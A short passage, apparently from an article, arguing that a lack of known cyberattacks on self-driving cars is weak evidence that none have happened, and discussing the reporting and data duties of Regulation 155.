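The absence of known attacks is also fairly weak evidence that none have happened. Self-driving cars are still a small share of traffic, and investigators could mistake a brief steering attack for a driving error. Manufacturers report yearly to the approval authority under Regulation 155, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. It does require data that investigators can use, which should make an attack easier to recognise, at least in cars approved under it.
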